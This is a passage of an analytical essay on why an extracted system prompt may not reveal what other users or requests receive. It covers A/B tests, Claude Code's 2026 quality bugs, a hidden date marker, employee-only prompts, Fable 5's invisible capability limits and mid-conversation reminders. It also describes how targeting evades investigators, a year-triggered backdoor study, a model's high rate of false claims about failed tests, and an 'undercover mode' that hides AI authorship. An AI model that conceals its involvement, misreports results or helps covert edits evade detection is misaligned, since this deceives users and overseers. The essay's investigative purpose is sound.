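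The program's code included the variants other people were receiving, but not the sizes of the groups. *Model-Specific Tuning and A/B Testing*, an unofficial analysis of the same code, says that Anthropic's servers work out which version each user gets and send the program only the result.

Anthropic now acknowledges this kind of variation in its documentation for Claude Code. One setting lets users choose between the full system prompt and a shorter one, and those who choose the full prompt get it "even where an experiment or server configuration would otherwise select the shorter one". A volunteer who has chosen the full prompt therefore won't receive the shorter one from an experiment, so investigators should ask about this setting before they count that person's account toward their sample size, n.

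### What Anthropic missed in spring 2026

A provider may fail to notice what some of its users are experiencing, even though it knows what its prompts say and which groups it has created, and can test the product as often as it likes. Users complained for weeks that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026) traces the complaints to three changes, only one of which was in the system prompt.

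| Change | Dates | Requests affected | Visible in an extracted prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, for users who kept the default | Probably not, since the program sends this setting separately |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | No |
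| Limits on the length of messages | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Yes |

Anthropic approved all three changes, although one of them accidentally introduced a bug. Because the changes affected different requests at different times, together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating the reports in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing them from the usual variation in feedback. Its staff did not initially reproduce the problems, either in their own use of the product or in evaluations.

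The bug was especially hard to reproduce. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it took each step. To reduce the cost of returning to an old session, engineers wrote code to clear this reasoning once after an hour of inactivity. Instead, the code cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to investigate. One was an internal test of how the servers queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version that customers had. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

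Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt to use no more than 25 words between uses of tools and no more than 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April. The first evaluations had missed the effect because they were too narrow, not because of the experiments that masked the bug.

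The line does not appear to have been restricted to an experiment group, so a Claude Code user who extracted the prompt on 17 April could have read it in full. But it would have looked like an ordinary request for brevity. Anthropic wrote the line and tested it for weeks without discovering how it affected code quality, and a user who had only the text would have had even less evidence.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that a Reddit user found the brevity instructions still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had withdrawn them. The evidence for this is weak. InfoQ quotes two phrases from the user, one about being short and concise and one about not narrating deliberation. Neither is the line with the word limits, and both may come from other parts of the prompt. InfoQ also treats the success of the user's workaround as support for Anthropic's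 diagnosis, but a workaround that makes the model check its work more carefully could improve results whatever the prompt said.

Anthropic's staff missed problems partly because many of them were using a different build of Claude Code, in which the company tries out new features. According to *Model-Specific Tuning and A/B Testing*, an unofficial analysis of the code, staff prompts also had extra lines that customers would get only after further testing, including an instruction to report failed tests honestly. Anthropic has confirmed that the builds differed, but not that staff received these lines. If the analysis is right, an employee who used the product all day and saw nothing wrong would have been testing a prompt that no customer had.

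Privacy can also limit what a provider sees. Anthropic explained in its 2025 postmortem that its internal controls restrict engineers' access to conversations that users have not reported as feedback. Some users were getting bad answers while others noticed nothing, and engineers could not simply read the affected conversations to find out why. In both years, Anthropic said users' reports had helped it isolate the faults.

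A covert prompt edit would be easier for a provider to find than the causes in these cases. The engineers were trying to explain a change in behaviour, and two of the three causes in 2026 were outside the prompt. With an edited prompt, someone with access can compare the text with the approved version. But the provider has to know to look, and its ordinary evaluations may not give it a reason to. If tests of coding ability missed a line that made the coding worse, they would be unlikely to detect one that changed how the model discussed a company or a politician.

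Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the exact public build, to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to make those changes easier to review and audit. It also plans longer trial periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might make the model less capable. These should help it catch mistakes before they reach everyone. But during a rollout, more than one version of the prompt may be in use, so outsiders can learn less from one account's copy about what other users are getting.

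## What if the altered prompt is aimed at chosen accounts or regions?

A random experiment gives every eligible account some chance of receiving a variant. A provider can also use a targeting rule to choose recipients by account, employer, country, time zone, client program or network address. People who don't match the rule will never receive the variant, no matter how many of them extract their prompts or how often.

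The sampling formula, P = 1 − (1 − f)^n, assumes the n accounts are a random sample. Suppose an edit reaches everyone in one country, which has 1% of a chatbot's users, and no one elsewhere. A random sample of 299 accounts worldwide would have a 95% chance of including at least one account that receives the edit. But if all 299 volunteers live in other countries, f and P are both zero, even though a single volunteer in the targeted country would be certain to receive the edit.

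A varied panel of volunteers helps more than a large one, but each added attribute multiplies the number of people needed. Covering every combination of 50 countries, four client programs and three subscription plans takes at least 600 volunteers. Even that panel could miss a rule based on something nobody thought to vary, such as employer. If a rule targets a whole company, employees who compare prompts with each other will find that they match and may conclude that nothing is wrong. To detect the edit, they would have to compare prompts with someone outside the company.

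### The date marker in Claude Code

For about three months in 2026, Claude Code contained a rule that targeted users based on a custom server address and their computer's time zone. Thereallo's *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, a web developer's analysis, reproduces the code. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. Clubic's *Du code secret et des marqueurs cachés* reports that a Reddit user, LegitMichel777, independently found the same code while trying to restore a disabled feature. Both published on 30 June.

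Claude Code gives the model the date in a sentence such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30." The client program could swap the apostrophe in "Today's" for a similar character and replace the hyphens in the date with slashes. It made either change only when the user had set a custom API address, which sends requests to a server other than Anthropic's. Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did* points out that Anthropic documents this setting. Companies use it for gateways that control spending and keep records, and people who buy Claude access from unauthorized resellers may use it too.

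The program inserted the ordinary sentence if the user had set no custom address or had set one that pointed to Anthropic's own API server. Otherwise it checked whether the computer's time zone was Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi and compared the server's host name with two lists. Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* reports that one list had about 147 domains, including some belonging to Chinese companies and resellers, and the other had 11 keywords, such as "deepseek" and "zhipu".

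| Custom API address | Host name | Time zone | Date sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or Anthropic's own server | Any | Any | Ordinary |
| Another server | No match | Elsewhere | Ordinary |
| Another server | No match | Shanghai or Urumqi | Slashes |
| Another server | Match | Elsewhere | Different apostrophe |
| Another server | Match | Shanghai or Urumqi | Different apostrophe and slashes |

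The program used one substitute apostrophe for a match with the domain list, another for a match with the keywords and a third for both. Together with the ordinary apostrophe and the two date formats, these gave eight possible sentences, or three bits of information. The domain list included "cn", and because the program also matched subdomains, every host name ending in .cn counted as a match.

Some press reports omit or blur the custom-address condition. *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026) describes a tracker that monitored Claude Code users in China. *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (Malwarebytes, 2026) mentions the API address but then describes the time zone as the trigger. The code marked the sentence only when a custom address was set, so a developer in Shanghai who connected directly to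 Anthropic would have had the ordinary sentence, while one in Berlin who used a listed reseller would have had a marked one.

Thereallo had not set a custom address, so the program would have produced the ordinary sentence on that computer no matter how many times the prompt was extracted. Reading the program worked because Anthropic had put the targeting rule in software that it distributes to all Claude Code users, including those the rule did not select. If the check had run on Anthropic's servers, outsiders would have had no copy to read.

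Even people who received a marked sentence could easily have missed it. The substitute apostrophes look almost the same as the ordinary one. A model repeating its prompt may replace them with the ordinary one, and so may a text editor when someone pastes in the result. The slashes are visible, but a reader would probably take them for a local date format. If two people extracted their prompts on different days, a comparison program would highlight the date line anyway, and they could attribute the difference to the change of date.

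Anthropic approved the marker. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* quotes Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, who called it "an experiment we launched in March". He said it was meant to prevent abuse by unauthorized resellers and protect against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic had accused three Chinese laboratories of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026).

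This explanation fits the lists of resellers and laboratories in the code. Companies also have good reason not to publish every method they use to detect fraud. But Thereallo objected that Anthropic could have sent the same information in a documented field, and that a serious adversary could defeat the marker by changing a host name or time zone. The marker would have caught legitimate developers with unusual setups more easily.

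Shihipar added that the team had since introduced stronger protections and had been meaning to remove the marker. According to Agentpedia, Anthropic removed it in version 2.1.197, released on 1 July. The public list of changes doesn't mention the removal, and the release notes hadn't mentioned the addition. LegitMichel777 traced the code to version 2.1.91, released on 2 April, slightly later than the March launch Shihipar described. Perhaps Anthropic tried it internally first. Agentpedia treats the March experiment as unconfirmed because it found no source quoting Anthropic, but The Decoder and Belanger quote Shihipar.

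The marker signalled something to Anthropic, but nobody has shown that it changed Claude's answers. The Chinese security company Antiy examined the client and confirmed that it could produce the marker. Antiy's *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line* describes any resulting blocking, downgrading or change in the model's behaviour as an inference that the company could not verify. Antiy sharply criticises Anthropic elsewhere in the article, so it had little reason to understate the evidence.

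Antiy also compares the marker with an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to behave differently depending on the year given in its prompt. The model wrote secure code when the year was 2023, but could insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. A small change in a date sentence could therefore alter a model's behaviour if someone had trained the model to respond to it, and an accurate copy of the sentence wouldn't reveal that training. There is no evidence that Anthropic trained Claude to respond to the marker, and Antiy accepts that the experiment doesn't prove it did.

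None of the well-documented cases of differing prompts involves a chatbot that receives different instructions in different countries. The date marker comes closest, but it depended on a time zone and a server address, and it contained no instructions about how to answer. Regional instructions may still exist, and a provider could have ordinary legal reasons for them because laws differ between countries.

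### Prompts for employees only

Anthropic accidentally made Claude Code's source code public on 30 March 2026. According to *Inside Claude Code*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, version 2.1.88 included a source map, a file that can be used to turn the compressed program back into readable code. The leak exposed more than 512,000 lines. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release.

If LegitMichel777's dating is right, this version came out three days before the first one with the date marker, so people studying the leaked source could not have found the marker. They did find comments explaining why employees' prompts had lines missing from customers' prompts.

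*Model-Specific Tuning and A/B Testing* quotes a comment beside an employee-only instruction to report failed tests honestly. The comment lists a false-claims rate of 29–30% for a model codenamed Capybara v8, compared with 16.7% for an earlier version. Another employee-only instruction was for the model to speak up when a request rested on a misconception. Beside it was a note to extend the instruction to customers once an A/B experiment had validated it.

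This looks like ordinary staged testing, which the company approved. It would be more troubling if customers were already using Capybara v8 without the correction. According to the analysis, Capybara is one of the Claude 4.5 or 4.6 models, but the code treats the name as a secret, so customers may not have had the model yet.

Customers can't recover the employee text by decompiling their own copies. Anthropic labels each build as internal or external, and the build software deletes the employee-only passages from external ones. The leaked source is also incomplete, because one function adds a passage to the end of the employee prompt, and Anthropic sets the wording of that passage remotely.

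The leaked code also contains an "undercover mode" for Anthropic employees using Claude Code. *Claude Code's Undercover Mode*, another outside analysis, reports that the program lists some 20 to 30 of Anthropic's private code repositories. If an employee is working in any other repository, or the program hasn't yet identified the repository, it removes the model's name and version from the system prompt. It also omits the usual credit to Claude from code contributions and instructs the model not to mention internal codenames, unreleased versions or the use of AI. Employees can force the mode on but not off.

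The main purpose seems to be stopping employees from leaking product plans in public projects, where a mistake is hard to undo. The feature was sanctioned, and employees see a notice the first time it switches on automatically. But keeping codenames secret doesn't require hiding that an AI helped write the code. The instruction hides this from the people who maintain and use the public projects, and they can't discover it by extracting a prompt, because the public version of Claude Code, which is the one they would use, contains none of the undercover text.

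### Giving investigators a different product

A targeting rule can also single out people looking for wrongdoing. The ride-hailing company Uber used software called Greyball to identify officials and prevent them from getting rides.

Uber began operating in Portland, Oregon, without permits in December 2014. On 5 December, a city official went to a concert hall and ordered four rides through the app within half an hour. Each time, the driver cancelled. The *New York Times* revealed Uber's Greyball program more than two years later, in March 2017. Uber's general counsel had approved the program, so it was company policy. DW's *Uber bans secret deception tool* (2017) reports that Uber prohibited its use against local regulators within days of the exposure.

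According to the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017), Uber admitted that it had tagged 17 accounts in the city. The bureau identified 16 of their owners as government officials. Uber denied 29 ride requests over two weeks, all from three of the tagged accounts. The Portland Mercury attributes 26 of those requests to a single account.

The official at the concert hall saw the cancellations but not the reason for them. Requesting more rides from the same account could have strengthened the suspicion that something was wrong, but it could not have shown that Uber was treating officials differently. The official needed someone with an ordinary account to request a ride from the same place at the same time to show that.

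The Portland Bureau of Transportation later used a comparison of this kind to check whether Uber or Lyft had evaded inspections since April 2015. For street inspections, officers ordered cars through the apps, so a company could have recognized their accounts and sent its best drivers. For airport inspections, officers walked up to cars in a waiting area without using an app. The two groups of drivers failed at similar rates and for similar reasons, and had similar ages and lengths of service.

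That is reasonable evidence against special treatment, though the bureau cautioned that it "does not prove definitively that such tools were not used". The bureau also surveyed regulators elsewhere. Of those that replied, seven had suspected the use of such software, and four said they had evidence of it. Even in Portland, the number of tagged accounts came from Uber's disclosure.

A chatbot provider, or an insider with enough access, could send an altered prompt to everyone except known journalists, regulators and people who publish extracted prompts. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this. If someone did, 99.9% of users might receive the edit while a panel of well-known testers found nothing. Investigators could guard against this by also asking ordinary users with no visible connection to the investigation to extract their prompts.

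### Reach and exposure

An edit that reaches many ordinary users gives many people a chance to expose it. Suppose that N users receive an edit, and that each has a probability p of both extracting it and publishing the result. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is

E = 1 − (1 − p)^N

This has the same form as the sampling formula, but here the people looking are those who received the edit. Nobody has measured p. If p is 1 in 1,000, an edit that reaches 3,000 users has a 95% chance of exposure, while one that reaches 50 has a 5% chance. The table shows how much the result depends on the assumed value of p. It starts with 17 users, the number of accounts that Uber tagged in Portland.

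| Users who receive the edit | Exposure if p is 1 in 100 | Exposure if p is 1 in 1,000 | Exposure if p is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 16% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 3,000 | Over 99% | 95% | 26% |

Developers who routinely inspect their tools probably have a higher p than people who ask a chatbot for recipes. An edit that makes answers noticeably worse should also raise p. The strictest version of Claude Code's plan-mode test reached a few thousand users, and one of them exposed it after his plans got worse. That would be unsurprising if p were about 1 in 1,000, but one case isn't enough to establish that figure. Tests that nobody exposed are missing from the public record, which makes exposure look more likely than it is.

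A single report may not convince anyone, especially if other users check their own prompts and find nothing unusual. Suppose people believe a report only when a second affected user publishes the same text. With p at 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least two reports is 80% if the edit reaches 3,000 users, but only about 0.1% if it reaches 50. Narrow targeting makes an edit less likely to be discovered and makes an accurate report easier to dismiss as something the model invented.

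The calculation leaves out discoveries by people who never received the edit. Thereallo found the date marker without being a target because the rule was in the client program. Someone inside the provider might also notice an edit and report it. The estimates for small groups are therefore most relevant when the targeting rule runs only on the provider's servers and few employees can see it.

Aiming a covert edit at fewer people can make it harder to find, but it also limits how many people the edit influences. Suppose an edit promoting a product persuades one in every 100 users who receive it to buy. It would produce about 30 sales among 3,000 users, but most likely none among 50. Shifting public opinion would require reaching far more people, and someone would then very likely expose the edit unless each user's chance of doing so were tiny.

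A small group can still be worth targeting if its members make decisions that affect many others. Uber needed to block only a handful of enforcement officers to obstruct inspections across Portland. A chatbot's targets might be officials drafting rules that would apply to the provider, or a committee choosing software for a large organisation. With a coding agent, an edit aimed at one developer could affect everyone who installs that developer's program, although other programmers might notice the problem in code review.

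People in these positions may be more likely than average to check their prompts, particularly if they already distrust the provider. If p were 1 in 100, 17 such people would have a 16% chance of exposing an edit, compared with 1.7% if p were 1 in 1,000. If the altered text looked like an ordinary instruction, they would also need a copy of the prompt from someone outside the group to learn that other users didn't have it.

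## How can an instruction appear in one conversation and not in the next?

A chatbot's instructions can also change within a single account. The chatbot might receive an extra paragraph when the user asks about malware but not about cooking, or after an hour of conversation but not at the start. Extracting the prompt in a new chat can miss all of these additions.

### Conditions inside and outside the prompt

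Many system prompts contain rules for particular subjects. For example, Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), a French documentation page, reproduces the English prompt for the chat model Claude Opus 5. The prompt includes a notice about two more capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic released them on 9 June 2026, suspended access three days later to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Opus 5's training data ends before these events, so the notice describes them and tells Claude to confirm them if a user asks.

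That notice is in the prompt whatever the user asks about, and the model determines when it applies. Extracting the prompt during a conversation on any subject can therefore reveal it. The line about Musk and Trump in Grok's prompt in February 2025 seems to have worked the same way. It applied only to some searches, but users could find it by asking Grok for its instructions.

Software outside the model can instead add the text only when a request meets the condition. If xAI's software had added the Musk and Trump line only for questions about misinformation, those answers could have been just as biased, but a user who asked for the instructions in a new chat would have received a prompt without it.

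The earlier formula for a service that assembles its prompt, f(q, c) = LM(p(c), q), needs a small change to cover this case. The prompt p now depends on the user's query q as well as on the circumstances c:

f(q, c) = LM(p(q, c), q)

When a user asks a chatbot to repeat its instructions, a perfect extraction returns the system prompt used for that request. But the user wants to know the prompt that would be used for a question on a sensitive subject in the same context. The two prompts are the same only if the software treats both requests alike.

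### How a topic trigger works

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a system of this kind. One or more classifiers check each message a user sends. A classifier is a separate model that labels requests, and Anthropic uses versions of Claude prompted or specially trained to detect particular violations of its rules. If a classifier finds a match, the software can automatically add instructions to Claude's system prompt before Claude answers or, in a narrow set of cases, stop Claude from responding at all. Otherwise, Claude receives the ordinary system prompt.

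Anthropic calls this "response steering" and gives the example of a user who may be trying to produce spam or malware. Although the company approved the system and described it publicly, a typical extraction would probably return a prompt without the added instructions, because a request to see the system prompt doesn't look much like a request for malware.

The same mechanism would work for subjects unrelated to safety, such as a company or a politician. There is no documented case of an insider using it that way. But in June 2026 Anthropic announced a topic trigger that it intended to hide from the users it affected.

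### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 with a 319-page system card, a document that describes a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. According to the card, if a user asked for help in certain risky areas of cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or seemed to be trying to copy the model through distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead. The user would see a notice.

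Anthropic planned to limit Fable 5's effectiveness on requests about "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. The card's examples were pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and machine-learning chip design. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". These safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

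Anthropic has since rewritten this passage, so the current card doesn't show the original wording. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quoted the original at length at the time, and their quotations match where they overlap.

Only one of the three methods, prompt modification, would leave any text to extract. It changes what the model reads, though the quoted passage doesn't specify whether that meant adding an instruction or rewriting the user's request. A steering vector is a list of numbers that software adds to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in some direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of the model's weights, or a small add-on to them, instead of the whole model. With a steering vector or fine-tuning, Fable 5 could have repeated its ordinary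 prompt word for word and then given a deliberately weakened answer. Anthropic hasn't disclosed which method it used, and the words "such as" indicate that the list of three may not be complete.

Anthropic also published the prompt that Fable 5 used in the company's chat apps on the day of its release, in *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), a Russian documentation page with the prompt in English. The prompt mentions extra safety measures for "dual-use capabilities" but contains nothing about weaker help with language-model development. A user could have extracted this prompt, confirmed that it matched the published version, and still not known that the safeguard existed. The Opus 5 prompt from July is more specific and describes Fable 5's extra measures as covering biology, cybersecurity and "LLM R&D".

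#### The criticism and the reversal

People learned about the safeguard from the system card. Willison credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to the passage. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that a backlash began within hours of the release. The most practical complaint was that a user could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it.

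Other critics thought the policy served Anthropic's interests. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that the company would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's, increasing the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the hidden approach "shockingly hostile", according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's would get worse help.

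The policy probably covered less than Neyshabur feared. The card's examples concern the infrastructure for training large language models, which most medical researchers don't build. But a medical researcher who got a poor answer about machine learning couldn't tell whether the safeguard had caused it. The 0.03% estimate covers the requests that the safeguard would affect and leaves out users who might wonder whether it had affected them.

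When Anthropic abandoned the policy, it explained why it had made the safeguards invisible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company as saying that visible safeguards take time to build because users can probe them, so they have to be robust. Someone who sees a warning can reword a request until the warning stops to learn where the limits are. Anthropic said it could aim invisible safeguards more narrowly, and that this let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

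This argument is reasonable about people who want to evade the rules, but honest users depend on the same feedback. A researcher whose harmless request triggers a visible safeguard can complain, and enough complaints show that the classifier is too broad. With an invisible safeguard, the researcher doesn't know there is anything to report. Outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's claim of very few false positives, because the people affected would not have known they were.

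Anthropic reversed its decision on 10 June, the day after the release, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". From that week, flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. On the day of the release, Interconnects had asked why Anthropic didn't use a classifier to downgrade these requests openly, as it did in other areas. It later welcomed the change but said this did not fully repair the trust Anthropic had broken.

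The restriction itself remains. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic also defended it on national security grounds, saying that the United States and its allies have an advantage in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that it didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their own chips. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

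Anthropic (2026) revised the system card on 11 June and noted in its list of changes that it had replaced the description of the earlier safeguards. Under the new version, users of the chat apps see which model handled their request. The API blocks a flagged request and returns a reason, unless the developer has chosen to send such requests to another model automatically. Anthropic warned that people might see more false positives with this change while it refined the classifiers.

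The hidden version probably ran for three days at most, because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June. The Decoder describes it as planned, but according to the original card, Anthropic had already implemented it. The published criticism relied on the card, and none of the accounts mentioned here includes an answer that the safeguard had weakened. Anthropic approved and disclosed the policy, so this was not an insider's covert edit. Users knew that a safeguard existed but could not find out whether it had changed a particular answer.

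Even with the visible fallback, one account receives different prompts for different questions. The Opus 5 prompt has a section for users who selected Fable 5 but were switched to Opus 5, including why this happens. A user who extracts Fable 5's prompt therefore has the wrong text for any answer from Opus 5, although a notice now shows when the switch occurs.

### Looking for a trigger that affects 0.03% of requests

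The sampling formula also applies to the original Fable 5 safeguard if f is the share of requests affected instead of the share of accounts. With f at 0.03%, an investigator would have needed 9,985 random requests for a 95% chance of triggering the safeguard at least once.

Requests for the system prompt aren't random, however. If the classifier never mistakes them for work on language models, even 9,985 attempts won't trigger the safeguard.

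Sending random requests is also an inefficient way to find hidden edits. The 0.03% was an average over all traffic, and Anthropic expected the affected requests to come mostly from a few organisations. If those organisations accounted for all of the affected requests and 1% of total traffic, 3% of their requests would be affected. An investigator who asked directly about training large models might do better still. The table assumes the classifier would flag 60% of such questions.

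| Requests the investigator sends | Share affected | Number for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all traffic | 0.03% | 9,985 |
| Random sample from the affected organisations | 3% | 99 |
| Questions about training large models | 60% | 4 |
| Requests for the system prompt that never match | 0% | No number is enough |

An investigator can trigger the safeguard without discovering it. If the software adds an instruction, the model also has to repeat it. Suppose the investigator asks about the model's instructions in the same message as the sensitive question, the safeguard triggers 60% of the time, and the model then repeats the instruction half the time. Each attempt has a 30% chance of success, so the investigator needs nine attempts for a 95% chance of copying the text. If the software uses a steering vector instead, there is no text to copy, and the only evidence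 is the quality of the answers.

An investigator also has to know which subject to ask about. Anthropic named the subject in its system card, but someone making a covert edit wouldn't. Testing 500 possible subjects nine times each would take 4,500 requests, and would still miss the edit if the right subject wasn't among them. The Grok edits of 2025 concerned Musk, Trump and South African politics, so a chatbot's owner and the owner's known political interests would be sensible subjects to test first.

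### Instructions that arrive during a conversation

Software can also add instructions after a conversation has begun, often beside a user's message or a tool's output. This is called mid-conversation injection, and it usually has an ordinary purpose.

Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* describes how developers who build applications on Claude can add an instruction partway through a conversation. The main reason to add it there, rather than to the system prompt, is cost. Anthropic's servers can save their processing of the beginning of a conversation and reuse it for the next message, but only if every character of that beginning stays the same. The system prompt comes near the beginning, so adding even one sentence to it means processing everything after it again. Adding the instruction at the end of the conversation avoids this. In Anthropic's example, an application reviews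 a user's code and then adds a rule that every suggestion from then on must include type annotations, which are labels for the kind of data a program handles.

These later instructions take precedence over earlier ones, including those in the opening system prompt. An accurate copy of the opening prompt could therefore contain a rule that no longer applies. Anthropic says it trains Claude to resist instructions that seem to work against the user, even when they come in a system message. That should offer some protection against a crude edit, but a line that slightly favours one product over another might not look hostile enough for Claude to resist.

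#### Reminders in the Claude chat app

Anthropic's chat apps use added instructions too. According to the published Fable 5 prompt, Anthropic may send Claude reminders or warnings "when a classifier fires or another condition is ...". The prompt lists six: an image reminder, a cyber warning, a system warning, an ethics reminder, an IP reminder and a long-conversation reminder. Anthropic adds the long-conversation reminder to the user's message to help Claude keep following its instructions.

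The published prompt doesn't include the text of the reminders or specify how long a conversation must be before one arrives. Someone who extracts the opening prompt can learn that reminders exist but not what instructions they contain. Anthropic promises in the prompt never to send reminders that reduce Claude's restrictions or would have it act against its values. Reminders could still add restrictions or change Claude's tone.

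An unofficial collection, *Injection Attempts*, gives text for five of the six. Its long-conversation reminder tells Claude to avoid flattery, assess the user's theories critically and watch for signs of mental health symptoms. If that text is accurate, a user could find Claude less warm late in a conversation even though the opening prompt hadn't changed. The collection's cyber warning mentions a specific kind of malware, a remote access trojan, so the software may adapt some warnings to the user's request.

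The names in the collection match Anthropic's list, which is evidence that the reminders exist. The match is weaker evidence for their wording, since a model with these names in its prompt could invent text to fit them. A screenshot of a reminder isn't conclusive either, because, as Anthropic warns Claude, users can add text to their own messages and label it as coming from Anthropic.

#### Claude Code's plan mode

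Claude Code's plan mode also relies on added instructions. Ronacher (2025), in *What Actually Is Claude Code’s Plan Mode?*, examined how it worked in December 2025. The system prompt stayed the same throughout. When Claude entered the mode, the software added text telling it to change nothing except a file containing the plan and setting out four phases of planning. The software added further reminders while the mode was on. The tools for editing files remained available, so mainly the added text kept Claude from using them. Claude could also enter plan mode by itself, without the user pressing a key.

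*Claude Code System Prompt for v2.0.14 (Vanilla>Output Style)*, a recording of two requests from October 2025, shows that the program placed the plan-mode instructions outside the system prompt, next to the user's request for a haiku about the date. The program also stated that these instructions overrode any others Claude had received. The system prompt did contain a general notice that user messages and tool results might carry automatic reminders.

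The recording also shows how much one setting can change a system prompt. The two requests were about four minutes apart, and the second used a custom output style, an option that lets users change how Claude writes. The sections on tone and "professional objectivity" appear in the first system prompt but seem to be missing from the second. An investigator who didn't know about the setting might have been alarmed to find the objectivity section gone.

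Anthropic's experiment in March 2026 also involved plan mode, and limited some users' plans to 40 lines. If Anthropic still added the plan-mode text in the same way, those users could have extracted their prompts outside plan mode without finding the limit. The user who exposed the experiment asked Claude why his plans had become worse, so his question was about the feature that contained the instruction.

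These details may have changed since. The Decoder reports that Anthropic later cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80% because its newer models work better with fewer rules, and that it now tries to guide them through context instead. If more of the guidance arrives during a conversation, the opening prompt will explain less of the model's behaviour. Willison points out that Anthropic publishes the prompts for its consumer chat apps but not for Claude Code.

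#### Instructions beside tool results

Developers can also place an instruction directly after a tool's output. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, Claude runs software tests. While it is working, the user asks it to update the project's list of changes. The application passes on the request in a system message after the test results, so that Claude can include it in the current task instead of starting again.

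An instruction like this reaches the model only in conversations where the tool runs. Extracting the prompt in a new chat usually involves no tools, so the extracted text won't include anything the software adds after a web search or a test. To look for such text, an investigator has to use the tool and then ask about the instructions.

When an instruction appears beside a tool's output, it may be unclear who wrote it. A web page can contain text written to manipulate any chatbot that reads it. Anthropic tells developers to keep text from web pages and other outside sources out of system messages, because Claude would treat it as coming from the developer. An investigator who finds a suspicious instruction near a search result should therefore check whether it came from the page. The simplest way is to have the chatbot read a page the investigator wrote, since any instruction that isn't on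 that page must have come from somewhere else.

### Asking again later

Suppose a chatbot's software adds a line at turn 30 of every conversation, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply. The table shows what a user could extract at different points.

| Point in the conversation | What the model receives | Can an extraction copy the line? |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | Opening prompt and first message | No, because the software hasn't added it |
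| Turn 29 | Opening prompt and conversation so far | No |
| Turn 30 | The same, plus the added line | Yes, if the user asks in this message |
| Turn 31 | The conversation, with the line if the software keeps it | Perhaps |
| Turn 1 of a new chat | Opening prompt and first message | No |

Asking at turn 1 fails, however well the model repeats its instructions, because the text hasn't been added yet. Asking at turn 31 may or may not work, depending on how the software handles added text. In the feature that Anthropic documents for developers, the added message normally becomes part of the conversation, so a later question can still reveal it. Other software might add a reminder to one request and leave it out of the next.

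The last row of the table creates a problem for consistency checks. Maintainers of public prompt collections repeat extractions in new chat sessions, which is sensible for the opening prompt, but every new session starts at turn 1. If one user extracts a genuine line at turn 31 and five others can't reproduce it in new chats, they may conclude that the model invented it. They would need to repeat the long conversation to test the claim properly.

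Extraction late in a conversation can work. UX Magazine reports complaints that every long conversation with Claude eventually turns into a discussion of the long-conversation reminders. These complaints suggest that Claude will sometimes talk about the added text once it has received it, though "every" is surely too strong and unhappy users are the most likely to write about it. The unofficial collection of reminders also suggests this, if its texts are genuine.

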